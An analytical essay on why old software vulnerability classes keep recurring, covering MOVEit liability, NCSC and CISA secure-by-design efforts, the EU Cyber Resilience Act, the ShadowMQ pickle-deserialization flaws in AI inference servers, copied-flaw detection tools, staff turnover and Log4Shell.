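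Three other defendants have already agreed to pay, though none of them wrote the faulty query. Law360's *In re*, a page that tracks the litigation, lists a $2.4 million settlement by a family-owned Nebraska bank in March 2026. In April, Bank of America and the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $2.5 million to nearly 200,000 people, or roughly $13 each before any legal fees.

So far, this case therefore supports Anderson's point about who bears the loss. A large judgment against Progress would change that, but it would come at least four years after the theft. A manager deciding in 2020 whether to pay for a safer database interface could hardly have given that prospect much weight.

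### Which flaws are excusable?

A negligence claim raises the question of whether a competent vendor would have avoided the flaw. In 2007, Christey proposed judging whether a vulnerability was "unforgivable" by how well known the mistake was and how easily somebody could find and exploit it. The NCSC instead considers how easily the vendor could have prevented the flaw.

Its researchers took MITRE's 2023 list of 25 classes and reduced the recommended remedies to eleven. They gave each remedy a score from 1 (easy or cheap) to 3 (hard or expensive) for cost, for how widely developers know it, and for technical feasibility. A total of 3 or 4 counts as easy, 5 or 6 as medium, and 7 to 9 as hard. Six of the eleven show the range:

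| Remedy | Cost | Knowledge | Feasibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (easy) |
| Escaping output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (easy) |
| Converting input to a safe form, such as a number | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 (medium) |
| Using a safe library or framework | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 (medium) |
| Secure architecture and design | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 (hard) |
| Choosing a safer language | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 (hard) |

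An assessor judges a vulnerability by looking up the remedies that would have prevented it, and classes it as unforgivable if any of them is easy.

The NCSC's worked example is an unnamed SQL injection flaw, almost certainly the one in MOVEit. Both have a severity rating of 9.8 out of 10, and the web address given for the example's technical analysis resembles the title of a MOVEit analysis in the paper's bibliography. The vendor had made three changes. It replaced a query built by joining strings with a safer SQL library and removed a function that took query values from the user (both medium difficulty), and it cleared variables before using them (easy), which the NCSC counts as checking input. The NCSC accepts that the flaw was hard to find, but concludes that, because one remedy was easy, the flaw "should not have existed".

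That verdict is reasonable, but its basis is strange. Joining strings caused the injection, yet the fix for it scored only medium. The easy score came from clearing variables, which is surely the least important of the three changes.

The same rule gives odd results elsewhere. Fourteen of the 25 classes have at least one easy remedy in the NCSC's table. These include out-of-bounds write but not XSS, because the table lists only libraries and frameworks for XSS. Yet the paper's example of escaping output is replacing `<` with `&lt;`, a standard defence against XSS. The method is meant for judging individual vulnerabilities, so a careful assessor could correct this.

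A deeper problem is that the scores measure how easy a remedy is to apply, not how well it works. For unsafe deserialization, the table's only remedy is checking input, which scores as easy. But a malicious Python pickle can run code while it is being loaded, before the program has anything to check. For SQL injection, a sensible check on surnames accepts the apostrophe in O'Reilly, even though an apostrophe can change the query. Most of the easy remedies depend on programmers remembering to apply them everywhere, while the ones that worked at Google score medium or hard.

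The scores also assume that the vendor applies the remedy from the start of development. Adding it later raises the cost and difficulty "dramatically", in the NCSC's words. An unforgivable flaw is therefore one that the vendor should have designed out, but it may still be expensive to remove from a twenty-year-old product.

Remedies can get easier, however. If a safe framework were free and came as the default in every new project, its cost and knowledge scores might each fall from 2 to 1. The total would then be 4, and many flaws that are now forgivable would become unforgivable. The NCSC wants this kind of change, and asks the makers of operating systems and frameworks to offer only interfaces that rule out the common vulnerability classes. It attributes a 41% fall in vulnerabilities between Windows XP and Windows Vista to Microsoft's ban on a group of unsafe C functions. Microsoft changed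 a great deal else between those versions, so the ban probably doesn't account for the whole fall, but the example does come from a firm other than Google.

### Pledges, contracts and laws

CISA first tried persuasion. In May 2024 it released its Secure by Design pledge, which it had drafted with industry. Signers aim to make measurable progress on seven goals within a year. One is to reduce one or more vulnerability classes across their products. The others concern stronger logins, default passwords, patch installation, a policy for outsiders who report flaws, accurate CVE records, and evidence that helps customers detect intrusions. Richberg, who co-led the work for industry, testified that 68 companies signed at the launch and over 250 had signed by December 2024.

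The number of signers is a poor guide to results. A company meets the goal on vulnerability classes by demonstrating "actions taken towards enabling a significant measurable reduction", which it could do without removing any flaws. Each signer also chooses its own class and way of measuring, and Richberg expected both outcomes and methods to vary a great deal, so nobody can combine the signers' reports into one figure for flaws prevented.

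RunSafe's experience suggests that the pledge may change documentation sooner than code. Fry attributed the company's move to Rust to its sense of duty as a security firm, but said the pledge had sped up plans to publish more about its products' security. After signing, RunSafe began to generate a software bill of materials, which lists the components in each release. The list is useful to customers but doesn't remove any flaws by itself.

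The pledge may also have improved CVE records. Lord and colleagues expected signers to publish the cause of each flaw, and publishers labeled the cause in a larger share of records in MITRE's 2025 data than a year earlier. But MITRE was also pressing publishers to do this, and many publishers never signed the pledge. Zorz thinks years of voluntary pledges have "underdelivered" and notes that CISA's 2026 review doesn't explain why. The pledge also left out physical products, and Fry said that no major maker of critical infrastructure equipment had signed.

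CISA's Secure by Demand guidance is aimed at buyers, who can make security a condition of the contract. According to Zorz, it encourages them to ask which vulnerability classes a vendor has eliminated, whether the product comes with a bill of materials, and whether the basic price includes security logs. This addresses Akerlof's problem directly, since a vendor that has done the security work can then charge for it.

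The buyer still has to know whether the vendor's answer is true. An assurance that the vendor takes injection seriously is worthless as evidence, but a vendor whose build tools reject queries made by joining strings can demonstrate this in a few minutes. Small customers also have little power to make demands of vendors. A national government has much more, and Fry proposed that the United States require Secure by Design in all the software and devices it pays for. However, a contract binds only the direct supplier, and many of MOVEit's victims were several firms removed from Progress, the company that made it.

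The European Union has gone further by making security a legal duty under its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. The duties take effect in stages. Under the timetable in the original text, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning since 11 September 2026 within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Had this applied to Progress in 2023, the first warning would have been due around the evening of 29 May. Prompt reports help other customers protect themselves, but they come after the flaw has done harm.

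The design duties start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to assess a product's risks, ship it in a secure default configuration and handle its vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. The maximum fine for breaking the main requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with Progress's 2025 revenue, 2.5% would be about $24 million, many times what MOVEit cost Progress in any period in the table.

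It is unclear how far the Act will cover old vulnerability classes. It forbids selling a product with *known* exploitable vulnerabilities, and Progress apparently didn't know about its flaw until attackers used it, although the class had been known for a quarter of a century. A regulator could argue that building queries by joining strings in 2028 fails the Act's broader requirement for security appropriate to the risks, but no authority can test that argument until the design duties apply. Products already on the market by December 2027 are exempt from those duties unless their makers substantially modify them.

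## How does copied code carry flaws from one firm to another?

Copied code can also bring an old flaw into a firm, and the flaw remains in the copies even if the original project later fixes it. A well-documented case is unsafe deserialization in inference servers, the programs that run a trained AI model and answer requests to it.

### The ShadowMQ flaws

In July 2024 Meta introduced Llama Stack, an open-source framework for building applications on its Llama models. Its default inference server passed messages between processes using ZeroMQ, a messaging library that Python programs access through the pyzmq package. The package's `recv_pyobj()` function receives bytes from a socket (an endpoint for messages from other programs) and passes them to Python's pickle module, which runs any function calls the sender put in them. Llama Stack used this function without checking who was sending the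 messages. If the socket was open to a network, anyone who could connect to it could run code on the server.

Researchers at Oligo told Meta about the flaw on 29 September 2024, and Meta released a repaired version that replaced pickle with JSON on 10 October, according to Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*. Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, but Meta's own CVE record from 23 October, copied in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2024), gives the same cause and the same repair.

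Oligo cites a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 from the security company Snyk and attributes a score of 6.3 to Meta. But the record shows that CISA entered the 6.3, after rating the possible damage as low. The higher score seems fairer for a server open to the network, since an attacker who can run code there can do nearly anything the server can.

Oligo Security then looked at other inference servers and found nearly the same pattern in five of them. It published the whole set in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

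| Project | CVE record published | Repair as of November 2025 | Known source of the copied code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | 23 October 2024 | JSON replaced pickle | None known |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | 1 May 2025 | The server checks that the sender has a secret key | None known |
| vLLM | 6 May 2025 | None, but a new engine became the default | None known |
| Modular Max Server | 18 November 2025 | msgpack, another data format, replaced pickle | vLLM and SGLang |
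| SGLang | None | Incomplete | vLLM |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | None | None known |

Meta and Modular removed the cause of the flaw. NVIDIA announced an update in its *Security Bulletin* (2025) on 29 April, and according to Oligo the new version attaches to each message an authentication code that only someone with the secret key can compute. This keeps out people without the key, but if the messages are still pickles, an attacker who takes over one trusted machine can use its key to run code on the others. In the GCVE (2025) record, NVIDIA described the flaw more narrowly than Oligo did, as one that required local access to the server. The security vendor Corgea has since described two more deserialization flaws in TensorRT-LLM, so the 2025 repair evidently didn't cover every place where the program rebuilt objects.

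The vLLM maintainers "decided not to fix this issue", according to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, although Oligo lists the flaw as fixed. It was in an old engine that they had already turned off by default, and the repair would have been "fairly invasive". They advised anyone still using the old engine across several machines to keep it on a secure network. Their decision was sensible, because few people ran vLLM that way and an attacker would first have had to take over the main machine or redirect its traffic. They did fix a more dangerous case of pickle over ZeroMQ, which arose when people combined vLLM with a system called Mooncake, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-18216 · Zeromq+1 · Zeromq+1* (2025).

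The number of servers at risk is unclear. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. An open socket is vulnerable to this flaw only if the program behind it unpickles the data it receives, and Oligo doesn't report how many did. When CISA assessed the Llama Stack flaw in October 2024, it recorded no exploitation.

### Copies and independent mistakes

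Oligo demonstrates copying in SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and reports that Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. It offers no comparable evidence that vLLM or NVIDIA copied from Meta. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support Oligo's conclusion that the whole chain came from one project copying another's code, or The Hacker News's claim that the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack was the root cause of the others.

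The vLLM flaw also works differently. In Llama Stack, the server unpickled messages sent to it, while in vLLM, the secondary machines connected to the main one and unpickled whatever it sent them. Two teams that wanted to pass Python objects between processes could easily have chosen pickle without seeing each other's code, especially as pyzmq offered a function for that purpose.

The ShadowMQ flaw therefore probably spread by copying from vLLM to SGLang and Modular, and several teams also made the same mistake independently. Fixing a copied flaw requires finding the copies. Where teams keep making the mistake independently, finding copies of Meta's code would not help much, and it would be better to change the function that makes the mistake easy.

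### Why repairs do not follow copies

Most programs use libraries as dependencies, with a project file that lists each library and the versions accepted. When a library's maintainers fix a flaw, automatic tools can compare that file with the CVE records and flag the need to update. A programmer who pastes a file from another project creates no such entry. SGLang's programmers recorded where their file came from, but only in a comment, which these tools ignore. The vLLM maintainers had no list of the people who had copied their code.

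The CVE records didn't make the connection either. Meta's record lists Llama Stack as the only affected product, so a company that checked its software against the register would have found no match for SGLang. The CVE Program's rule of one identifier for shared code works only if somebody knows about the sharing. Modular's users had to wait even for a separate record. By Oligo's account Modular patched its server in June 2025, five months before the date on NVD's *CVE-2025-60455 Detail* (2025). (The flaw affected only servers with an experimental option turned on, which may be why nobody hurried.)

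Even a maintainer who had seen Meta's repair couldn't have pasted it into another project, because Meta wrote its JSON code for Llama Stack's own messages. Each project would have had to write its own version. SGLang didn't even have a repaired version of the file it had copied from vLLM, because the vLLM maintainers replaced the engine around that file and never repaired the file itself.

One change in pyzmq could have reached most of these projects through an ordinary update. The pyzmq maintainer agreed with Oligo that using the function this way was unsafe, but considered it Meta's choice, not pyzmq's. The maintainer wrote that the function "shouldn't be used except for trusted sources, just like pickle itself". Jeremy Hylton had taken a similar view of pickle in 2001. The pyzmq maintainers added a clear warning to the documentation and rewrote their examples to have programs sign the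 messages they exchange.

Keeping the function and adding a warning to its documentation is understandable, because removing it would have broken programs that use it safely. But a programmer who copies a working call from another project has little reason to read the documentation. A less convenient name that includes the warning, such as React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, might do more, because a programmer who copies the call also copies the warning.

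Publishing a fix can also put unpatched copies at greater risk. The fix shows attackers which lines were vulnerable, and they can search public code for those lines as easily as defenders can.

### The same mistake in 2026

Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve was still unpatched when Oligo published its report in November 2025. Researchers have kept finding the flaw in new places in SGLang. In March 2026, the CERT Coordination Center described two SGLang modules that unpickled messages from unauthenticated ZeroMQ sockets. The maintainers fixed both in version 0.5.10. In May, GitLab's *CVE-2026-7301* (2026) recorded another such socket, which by default accepted connections from any network.

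By July another case had appeared, in a part of SGLang that helps spread very large models across machines. CERT Coordination Center's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported that no patch existed and that the maintainers had not replied. They had begun rewriting the code to use msgpack, and users could already turn pickle off, but it was on by default. SGLang's programmers clearly knew about the problem by then, but that was not enough to remove it quickly from a large program.

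Other projects had the same trouble:

- KTransformers, another inference program, unpickled messages in its scheduler from a socket open to all networks, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026). Three months later OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) described what appears to be the same socket in a newer version.
- LMDeploy called `recv_pyobj()` itself. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* explains that an attacker could send an ordinary web request telling the server which address to connect to, and then send it a malicious pickle from there. The program did check that the message was of the expected type, but only after unpickling it, which was too late.
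- LightLLM made the mistake by another route. NVD's *CVE-2026-26220 Detail* describes messages that arrived over WebSocket, a different way of connecting programs, and went straight to pickle.

LMCache, a program that speeds up inference servers by storing work they have already done, is the clearest case of developers not applying a published lesson. Its vulnerable versions begin with 0.3.9, released in October 2025, a year after Meta's repair. The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October 2026, when no patch was available, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026). By 16 October, OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed only versions before 0.5.6 as vulnerable, so the maintainers seem to have fixed the flaw within days.

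By default, LMCache's server accepts connections only from its own machine. But the project's published example configuration for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, opens the server to every network interface. An operator who copied that example lost the default's protection without writing any code.

Eight CVE records numbered 2026 describe the use of pickle on unauthenticated ZeroMQ sockets in four of these projects. None of the records shows that a project copied the code from elsewhere. Some of it may well be copied, but LightLLM's version can't be a simple copy of ZeroMQ code, and the SGLang cases include one in which a team repeated its own mistake.

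### How researchers find copied flaws

A repair gives a search tool two useful things, the vulnerable lines and the lines that replaced them. ReDeBug, an early detector, looks for places that still contain the old lines. VUDDY is a later tool for the same job, and both found unpatched copies on a large scale. A simplified repair and three pieces of code from other projects show what such tools can and can't do:

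```
- request = socket.recv_pyobj()          # the repair removes this line
+ request = check(socket.recv_json())    # and adds this one

A:  request = socket.recv_pyobj()
B:  msg = peer.recv_pyobj()
C:  msg = pickle.loads(websocket.receive())
```

A text search finds A. A detector that ignores variable names also finds B, though one line is too little to tell whether B's author copied it or wrote it independently. Neither approach finds C, which contains the same mistake written differently. The detector will also report A when the line is safe because the socket accepts messages only from a trusted process.

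In *Multi-Agent End-to-End Vulnerability Management for Mitigating Recurring Vulnerabilities*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often such tools are right. They collected 78 cases in which developers had carried a security patch from one codebase to another, covering 114 vulnerable functions in 13 open-source C projects. They combined ReDeBug with a tool that compares whole functions, then tried several ways of filtering out false alarms.

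| Method of checking the matches | Functions reported | Truly vulnerable | Share of reports that are right | Share of the 114 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An older filter based on the history of code changes | 297 | 78 | 26.3% | 68.4% |
| One AI model, without tools | 193 | 81 | 42.0% | 71.1% |
| A team of AI agents that can look up related code | 89 | 68 | 76.4% | 59.6% |

The agents missed more flaws than the older filter but raised about a tenth as many false alarms, 21 instead of 219. In one case, a Linux driver sent out a block of memory without filling all of it, which could leak its old contents. A detector flagged a similar function in a related version of Linux. The agents looked up the definition of the data that function sent, found that it filled every field, and correctly dismissed the report.

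The agents also wrote repairs, which did the same job as the developers' own patches for 51 of the 114 functions (45%). The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

While building their test set, Zheng and colleagues found that for 603 of 694 vulnerabilities in an earlier collection, the patch was identical in the original code and the copy. This figure may overstate how often copying the patch is enough to fix a copied flaw, because the collection consists largely of patches between branches of a single project, whose maintainers know that the branches share code. The collection also includes only copies that somebody found and repaired. Copies that passed between unrelated firms, as from vLLM to Modular, may have changed much more, and nobody can count the undiscovered ones.

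To find C in the example above, a tool needs a description of the mistake, not a sample of the code. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) built a system at IBM that writes such descriptions from past repairs. They began with 19,325 serious CVE records from 2022 to 2026, traced 2,710 code changes that repaired open-source flaws, and used the system to turn these into 1,033 rules. Each rule names the risky functions, shows unsafe and safe uses, and lists what to check before reporting a flaw.

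The system applies a rule in stages. It lists every call to the risky functions, uses simple checks to discard the obviously harmless ones, and gives each remaining call to an AI agent, which decides only whether the call breaks the rule. Other agents then try to trigger the suspected flaws in a running program. Across 14 programs, the system reported 2,933 possible flaws and obtained evidence from a running program for 644, or 22%. That evidence could be a crash, which is weaker than a working attack. The remaining 78% are not all false alarms, because some programs were too hard to set up for a test.

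The history of repairs also shows how often people make the same mistake without copying it. One of Wu and colleagues' rules rests on 13 CVE records of different Python projects putting outside text into an operating-system command. In PaddleOCR, a program that reads text in images, the outside text was the name of a folder the user had picked. The surrounding code differed so much between projects that a search for copied lines would have missed most of these flaws. The approach looks for misused functions, so it can't find a flaw in a program's overall design or a server that an operator has opened to the wrong network.

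### AI coding assistants

Many programmers now get code from an AI model where they would once have copied it from another project. Oligo argues that tools such as ChatGPT repeat common examples whether or not they are vulnerable, because they learn from real-world code. This is plausible, since public code still contains many unsafe uses of pickle. But a model also learns from the warnings about pickle, and Oligo gives no measurements of which has more influence.

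A useful test would give several generations of models the same programming tasks, without mentioning security, and count the flaws in each vulnerability class separately. A single overall rate could mislead, because an assistant might nearly always use bound parameters, which are short and common in public code, and still choose the wrong escaping for a link or unpickle messages from a socket. The test should also have a version that asks for secure code. In the password experiments, that request made a large difference to what students wrote, and a firm can add it to every assistant's instructions once instead of reminding each programmer.

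AI coding assistants could make copied flaws harder to trace. SGLang's file had a header naming vLLM, but a programmer who accepts a model's suggestion usually doesn't know which projects the pattern came from. Searching for matching lines still works if the model reproduces them closely, but not if it makes the same mistake with different code.

There is better evidence that AI can help carry repairs from one project to another. Besides reporting a flaw, Wu and colleagues' system writes a small patch and checks that the attack fails on the patched program and succeeds again once the system removes the patch. The second check matters because a patch that merely broke the program would also stop the attack. A firm could run such a system on all its code whenever a repair appeared anywhere, without knowing whether its programmers had copied the original code.

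Wu and colleagues leave people to decide whether to accept a patch and whether to disclose a flaw, and the inference servers show how much depends on those people. The vLLM maintainers knew about their flaw and chose not to fix it. SGLang's maintainers didn't answer CERT/CC in July. LMDeploy's maintainers, by contrast, replaced pickle with JSON and released the new version three weeks after a user reported the problem. The day before JFrog's disclosure, one GitHub user filed six more security reports about LMCache, and its maintainers had confirmed none of them when The Hacker News wrote about the flaw. If AI makes such reports easier to produce, maintainers will have many more to sort through.

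## What do organisations forget when staff leave?

A repair can stay in a program for years after the person who wrote it has changed jobs, but nobody else may know why it is there. A successor who finds an odd-looking check with no explanation may reasonably delete it. It is plausible that firms lose most of their safety lessons this way, but the evidence is mixed. If they do, they could prevent many old flaws from returning by keeping experienced staff longer or having them write more down.

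### Lessons at a space research centre

For *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues interviewed ten engineers in the flight software department of a national space research centre, which supports about 15 space missions. They chose the centre because they expected it to be good at learning from mistakes. They also held five interviews at four other organisations where failures can have severe consequences, in fields such as defence and healthcare.

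All ten engineers had met the same types of failure repeatedly. None knew of a formal process for working out lessons, and half said that nobody wrote the lessons down. Juniors went for help to one senior colleague with more than twenty years' experience. That colleague recalled a project manager phoning in tears because a satellite wouldn't start, although somebody had fixed the same failure three months earlier.

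Six of the ten said the team lost knowledge as people came and went. One engineer said that soon after she arrived, her senior colleague left and "so much knowledge was just gone within seconds".

But some failures came back without anyone leaving. One problem returned five months after the team had discussed it, because somebody forgot. Another returned because the people who fixed it hadn't told the rest of the group. The centre had a software guideline of 150 to 200 pages, but one engineer admitted to not consulting it very often. The senior colleague mentioned questionnaires for reviewing failures, but none of the other nine did.

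In at least one case, the team wrote a short guide to what to do and what to avoid after a repeated failure, and the problem stopped because people who joined later followed it. This suggests that a written lesson can stay useful after its authors leave, if new staff see it.

The researchers interviewed only ten people in one department, so they couldn't show how common any of this is. The lead researcher was a summer intern at the centre, whose advisers suggested whom to interview, and two of the ten interviewees are co-authors of the paper (though they took no part in the analysis). In most of the five outside interviews, people also described repeated failures, but only two of the five supported the finding about turnover. The researchers also relied on people's memories and didn't count failures, so they couldn't compare stable teams with changing ones.

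### How quickly a team's memory shrinks

Some invented figures show how fast a team could lose a lesson. Suppose that 20% of a team leaves each year, at random, and that nobody passes the lesson on. After five years,

```
share of witnesses still there = 0.8^5 = about 33%

chance that no witness is left:
  1 person saw the failure    = 0.67    = about 67%
  3 people saw the failure    = 0.67^3  = about 30%
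  10 people saw the failure   = 0.67^10 = about 2%
```

Two thirds of the witnesses have gone, but that matters much less if a failure had ten witnesses than if it had one. An engineer who explains a failure to two colleagues more than halves the chance that the team will lose the lesson within five years. A remaining witness still has to hear about new code before somebody repeats the mistake in it.

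Real departures are not random. Nassif and Robillard, in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, studied eight open-source projects, including Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser. They called a file abandoned when people who had since left were the last to edit at least 90% of its lines. Departures left 194 Chromium files abandoned in a typical three-month period, but an average of about 700 in the worst 5% of periods. An earlier study by Peter Rigby and colleagues compared real departures with simulated random ones and found a difference which suggested that developers who contributed more were less likely to leave. Simulations of random departures may therefore overstate the usual loss while missing an occasional very bad quarter.

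Abandoned files often stayed in the projects for long periods. That is a worry because maintainers of abandoned code work more slowly and are more likely to make mistakes, according to earlier research cited by Rigby and colleagues (abstract reproduced in It Will Never Work in Theory, *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, 2021). But the 90% measure assumes that only the last person to edit a line understands it, which ignores reviewers and anyone else who has read the code.

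### Turnover and defects

Audris Mockus studied a large project at the telecommunications company Avaya and found that customers were more likely to report software defects after staff had recently left. New arrivals made no apparent difference. Aranda (2011), in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, explains that this may be because they got simple tasks at first. Mockus's measures of organisational change accounted for over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, although the code's complexity mattered more.

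Avaya was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing at the time. Low morale and hurried handovers may have contributed to the result, so it can't be attributed to lost knowledge alone. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, applied Mockus's model to Chrome, whose team was growing rapidly. After adjusting for how many developers shared each part of the code, they found that both departures and arrivals were associated with *fewer* defects, which they had not expected.

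In *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Palyart and colleagues distinguished people who joined or left a project (external turnover) from those who moved between its parts (internal turnover). They divided five open-source projects into modules, measured how much code each group had written in each module over two six-month periods, and compared this with the number of later bug fixes relative to the module's size. They concluded that external turnover harms quality and that internal turnover has almost no effect.

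The details of that result don't fit the idea of lost knowledge well. Modules had more bug fixes where newcomers had been active, while the activity of people who then left made no clear difference. This is the reverse of what Mockus found. In four of the five projects, modules also had more bug fixes where long-standing developers were more active, so busy code may simply have more bugs, whoever writes it. Foucault and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically but got no usable results.

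Their conclusion also depends on the software used to extract the data. In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with four other tools that read a project's version history, and only one produced results that supported the original conclusion. Some of the differences came from small technical choices. For example, two tools ignored Python files whose names didn't end in `.py`, and so missed most of the modules in one project. In another project, Jenkins, Foucault and colleagues had found no clear link between departing developers and bugs, but two tools showed one.

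Hoess and colleagues call the conclusion "not stable", which is fair, but they haven't shown that turnover is harmless. With one tool, the estimated correlation between newcomers' activity and bugs in Jenkins ranged from −0.03 to 0.55. If the bottom of that range had been just above zero, the tool's result would have counted as support for the original conclusion. Five projects are probably too few to settle the question, whichever tool is used.

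### Departing engineers and vulnerabilities

These studies cover all bugs, most of which have nothing to do with security. Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010), in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, provide more direct evidence from Windows Vista, which had 66 publicly reported vulnerabilities by April 2009. For each of Vista's program files, they counted the engineers who had worked on it and since left Microsoft. Files with more former engineers tended to have more vulnerabilities. The researchers suggest that departing engineers may have taken with them an understanding of how the parts fitted together.

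Their figures give only slight support to this explanation. Vulnerabilities had a correlation of 0.270 with the number of former engineers who had worked on a file, 0.261 with the number still at Microsoft and 0.281 with the file's length, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A long file that people edit often will tend to have more former engineers, more current ones and more vulnerabilities. If lost knowledge were the main cause, one would expect a larger gap between the figures for former and current engineers.

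Flaws can also return in a project that has plenty of people. *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing Code Changes* (Shimmi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports 76 cases in ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, in which fixing one vulnerability created another. In 2018, for instance, a developer tried to fix a buffer overflow by making the block of memory slightly larger. The block was still too small for some images, and the new flaw lasted 313 days and six releases.

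Between four and seven maintainers contributed to ImageMagick in every six-month period, so the project was never left with a single expert, but that figure doesn't show whether the same people stayed. A botched repair is also a different problem from a new product that repeats a published mistake. It would be more informative to follow developers who had repaired a particular class of flaw and see whether it returned more often in code they had left than in code they still maintained, but none of these researchers did that.

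### Repeated accidents in other industries

The idea that knowledge leaves with people is much older in the chemical industry. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, argued that people learn from accidents but then leave, and the organisation forgets. He described four serious accidents in the British chemical industry that each happened again at the same company ten or more years later.

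One of ICI's divisions had tried to prevent this by writing the lessons down. It published 171 issues of a monthly safety newsletter between 1968 and 1983, and by the mid-1970s it was sending about 2,500 copies to ICI's own sites, other companies and academics. In *Accidents of the Next 15 Years?*, Kletz (2008) reported that most of the incidents described in the newsletter were still recurring 25 years after the last issue. The newsletter may have made accidents less frequent, but recording the lessons and sharing them, even with competitors, was not enough to stop the accidents from recurring.

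Economists have tried to measure how much knowledge firms lose. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet studied ambulance companies and found that staff turnover contributed twice as much to forgetting as the fading skills of staff who stayed. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* covers 2,732 quality improvements at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer and reports that forgetting also affected the gains from those improvements.

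The ambulance result is stronger evidence that departures matter than anything from software, but it may not transfer well. Ambulance crews need skills that come with practice and can't be learned from a manual. The rule about using bound parameters to prevent SQL injection takes a minute to read, so a company that loses its only expert on the subject can look it up, provided somebody there realises they need to.

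People who stay also forget accidents. The researcher Barry Throness asked a company's employees about real incidents from its safety records and found that their memory lasted only about three years, according to *How to Communicate Accidents*, a guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). At the invented departure rate of 20% a year, about half of the witnesses would still be at the company after three years, but many of them would remember too little to be much help. Employees remembered messages with a dramatic illustration up to eight times longer than plain text.

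Managers' priorities also change, and keeping every employee would not prevent that. OHS Insider's *Why do big companies continue to make the same safety mistakes* summarises research on organisations such as NASA and BP, which focused on safety after a serious error and then gradually returned to other goals.

### What people take to their next employer

An engineer who changes jobs may bring the new employer knowledge that the old one loses. Over five years, the team of ten in the invented example loses between six and seven people who witnessed a failure. If they all stay in the industry, they could take the lesson to six or seven other firms without those firms having to suffer the failure first.

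Some theories of turnover that Foucault and colleagues review also suggest that a moderate amount may be best, because a team's knowledge becomes narrow and out of date if nobody ever joins. In their own data, two of the most active newcomers to one part of Ansible, a tool for managing computers, worked at the cloud company Rackspace and wrote the code that connects Ansible to Rackspace's storage service. They presumably knew that service better than Ansible's regular developers did.

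There is less evidence that staff carry safety lessons to new employers. One engineer at the space centre tried to pass on experience when moving between projects, but the projects were for the same employer. None of the turnover studies tracked what developers did at their next firm.

It is easier to carry a rule than the means of enforcing it. A programmer who leaves Google for a small vendor can explain why the compiler should reject queries built by joining strings, but may have no authority to change the vendor's build tools. The new colleagues then have only one more piece of advice to remember. (Researchers who move between AI labs may face similar limits.)

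### Log4Shell

Log4Shell, one of the most serious vulnerabilities of recent years, arose in a project whose leading developer never left. The project, Log4j, is a free library that many Java programs use to record what they are doing. In 2021 attackers could take over a program that used it by sending a web request with text beginning `${jndi:` in place of the browser's name. When the program logged this text, Log4j treated it as an instruction to look something up and passed it to JNDI, Java's system for finding resources by name. JNDI then contacted the attacker's server, and Java ran the code that the server sent back. This was another case of a program treating outside data as instructions.

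Prechelt and Fischer (2026), in *More Secure Software Development via Cultural Analysis*, reconstructed how it got there from the project's code and public discussions:

- In July 2013 an outsider offered the JNDI feature, and Ralph Goers, who had founded the project, accepted it the next day.
- In November 2014 a user complained that Log4j was altering the text of log messages, and asked for a switch that would turn lookups off by default.
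- In 2016 the four leading developers discussed the complaint. They added a way to turn lookups off but left them on by default.
- In January 2018 somebody listed JNDI among the parts of Java that Log4j relied on, and Goers asked, "Where are we using JNDI?"

A colleague gave Goers the right answer, but nobody noticed the danger. The project learned of the vulnerability almost four years later. Turnover can't explain this, because the same person had approved the feature and then forgotten it.

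Prechelt and Fischer trace the flaw mainly to two cultural values. Log4j's developers believed that more functionality was better, and so did the designers of Java, who let JNDI load code from other computers by default. The program's size, about 480,000 lines, also made the danger harder to see. Prechelt and Fischer rule out ignorance of security, since the developers had already documented two earlier vulnerabilities. They also rule out an unqualified reviewer, because nobody knew the software better than Goers, who let the feature through. Two of the four leading developers replied to a draft and agreed with this account. Goers added that the extra features were a side effect of wanting a large and lively community.

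The 2016 decision supports this explanation well, because the developers had a safer option and chose to preserve a feature instead. Some of the other evidence is weaker. When a developer finally proposed turning lookups off by default, the stated reasons were confusion, inconsistency and speed, which Prechelt and Fischer take as a sign of the team's values. But the proposal dates from November 2021, the month the project learned of the vulnerability, and developers often avoid mentioning a security problem in public until users can install the fix.

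It is also hard to separate the effects of culture from those of turnover. The developer who wrote the first version of Log4j used to reject 95% of requests for changes, and did not join the project that produced the second version. Had that developer stayed, they might well have rejected the JNDI feature.

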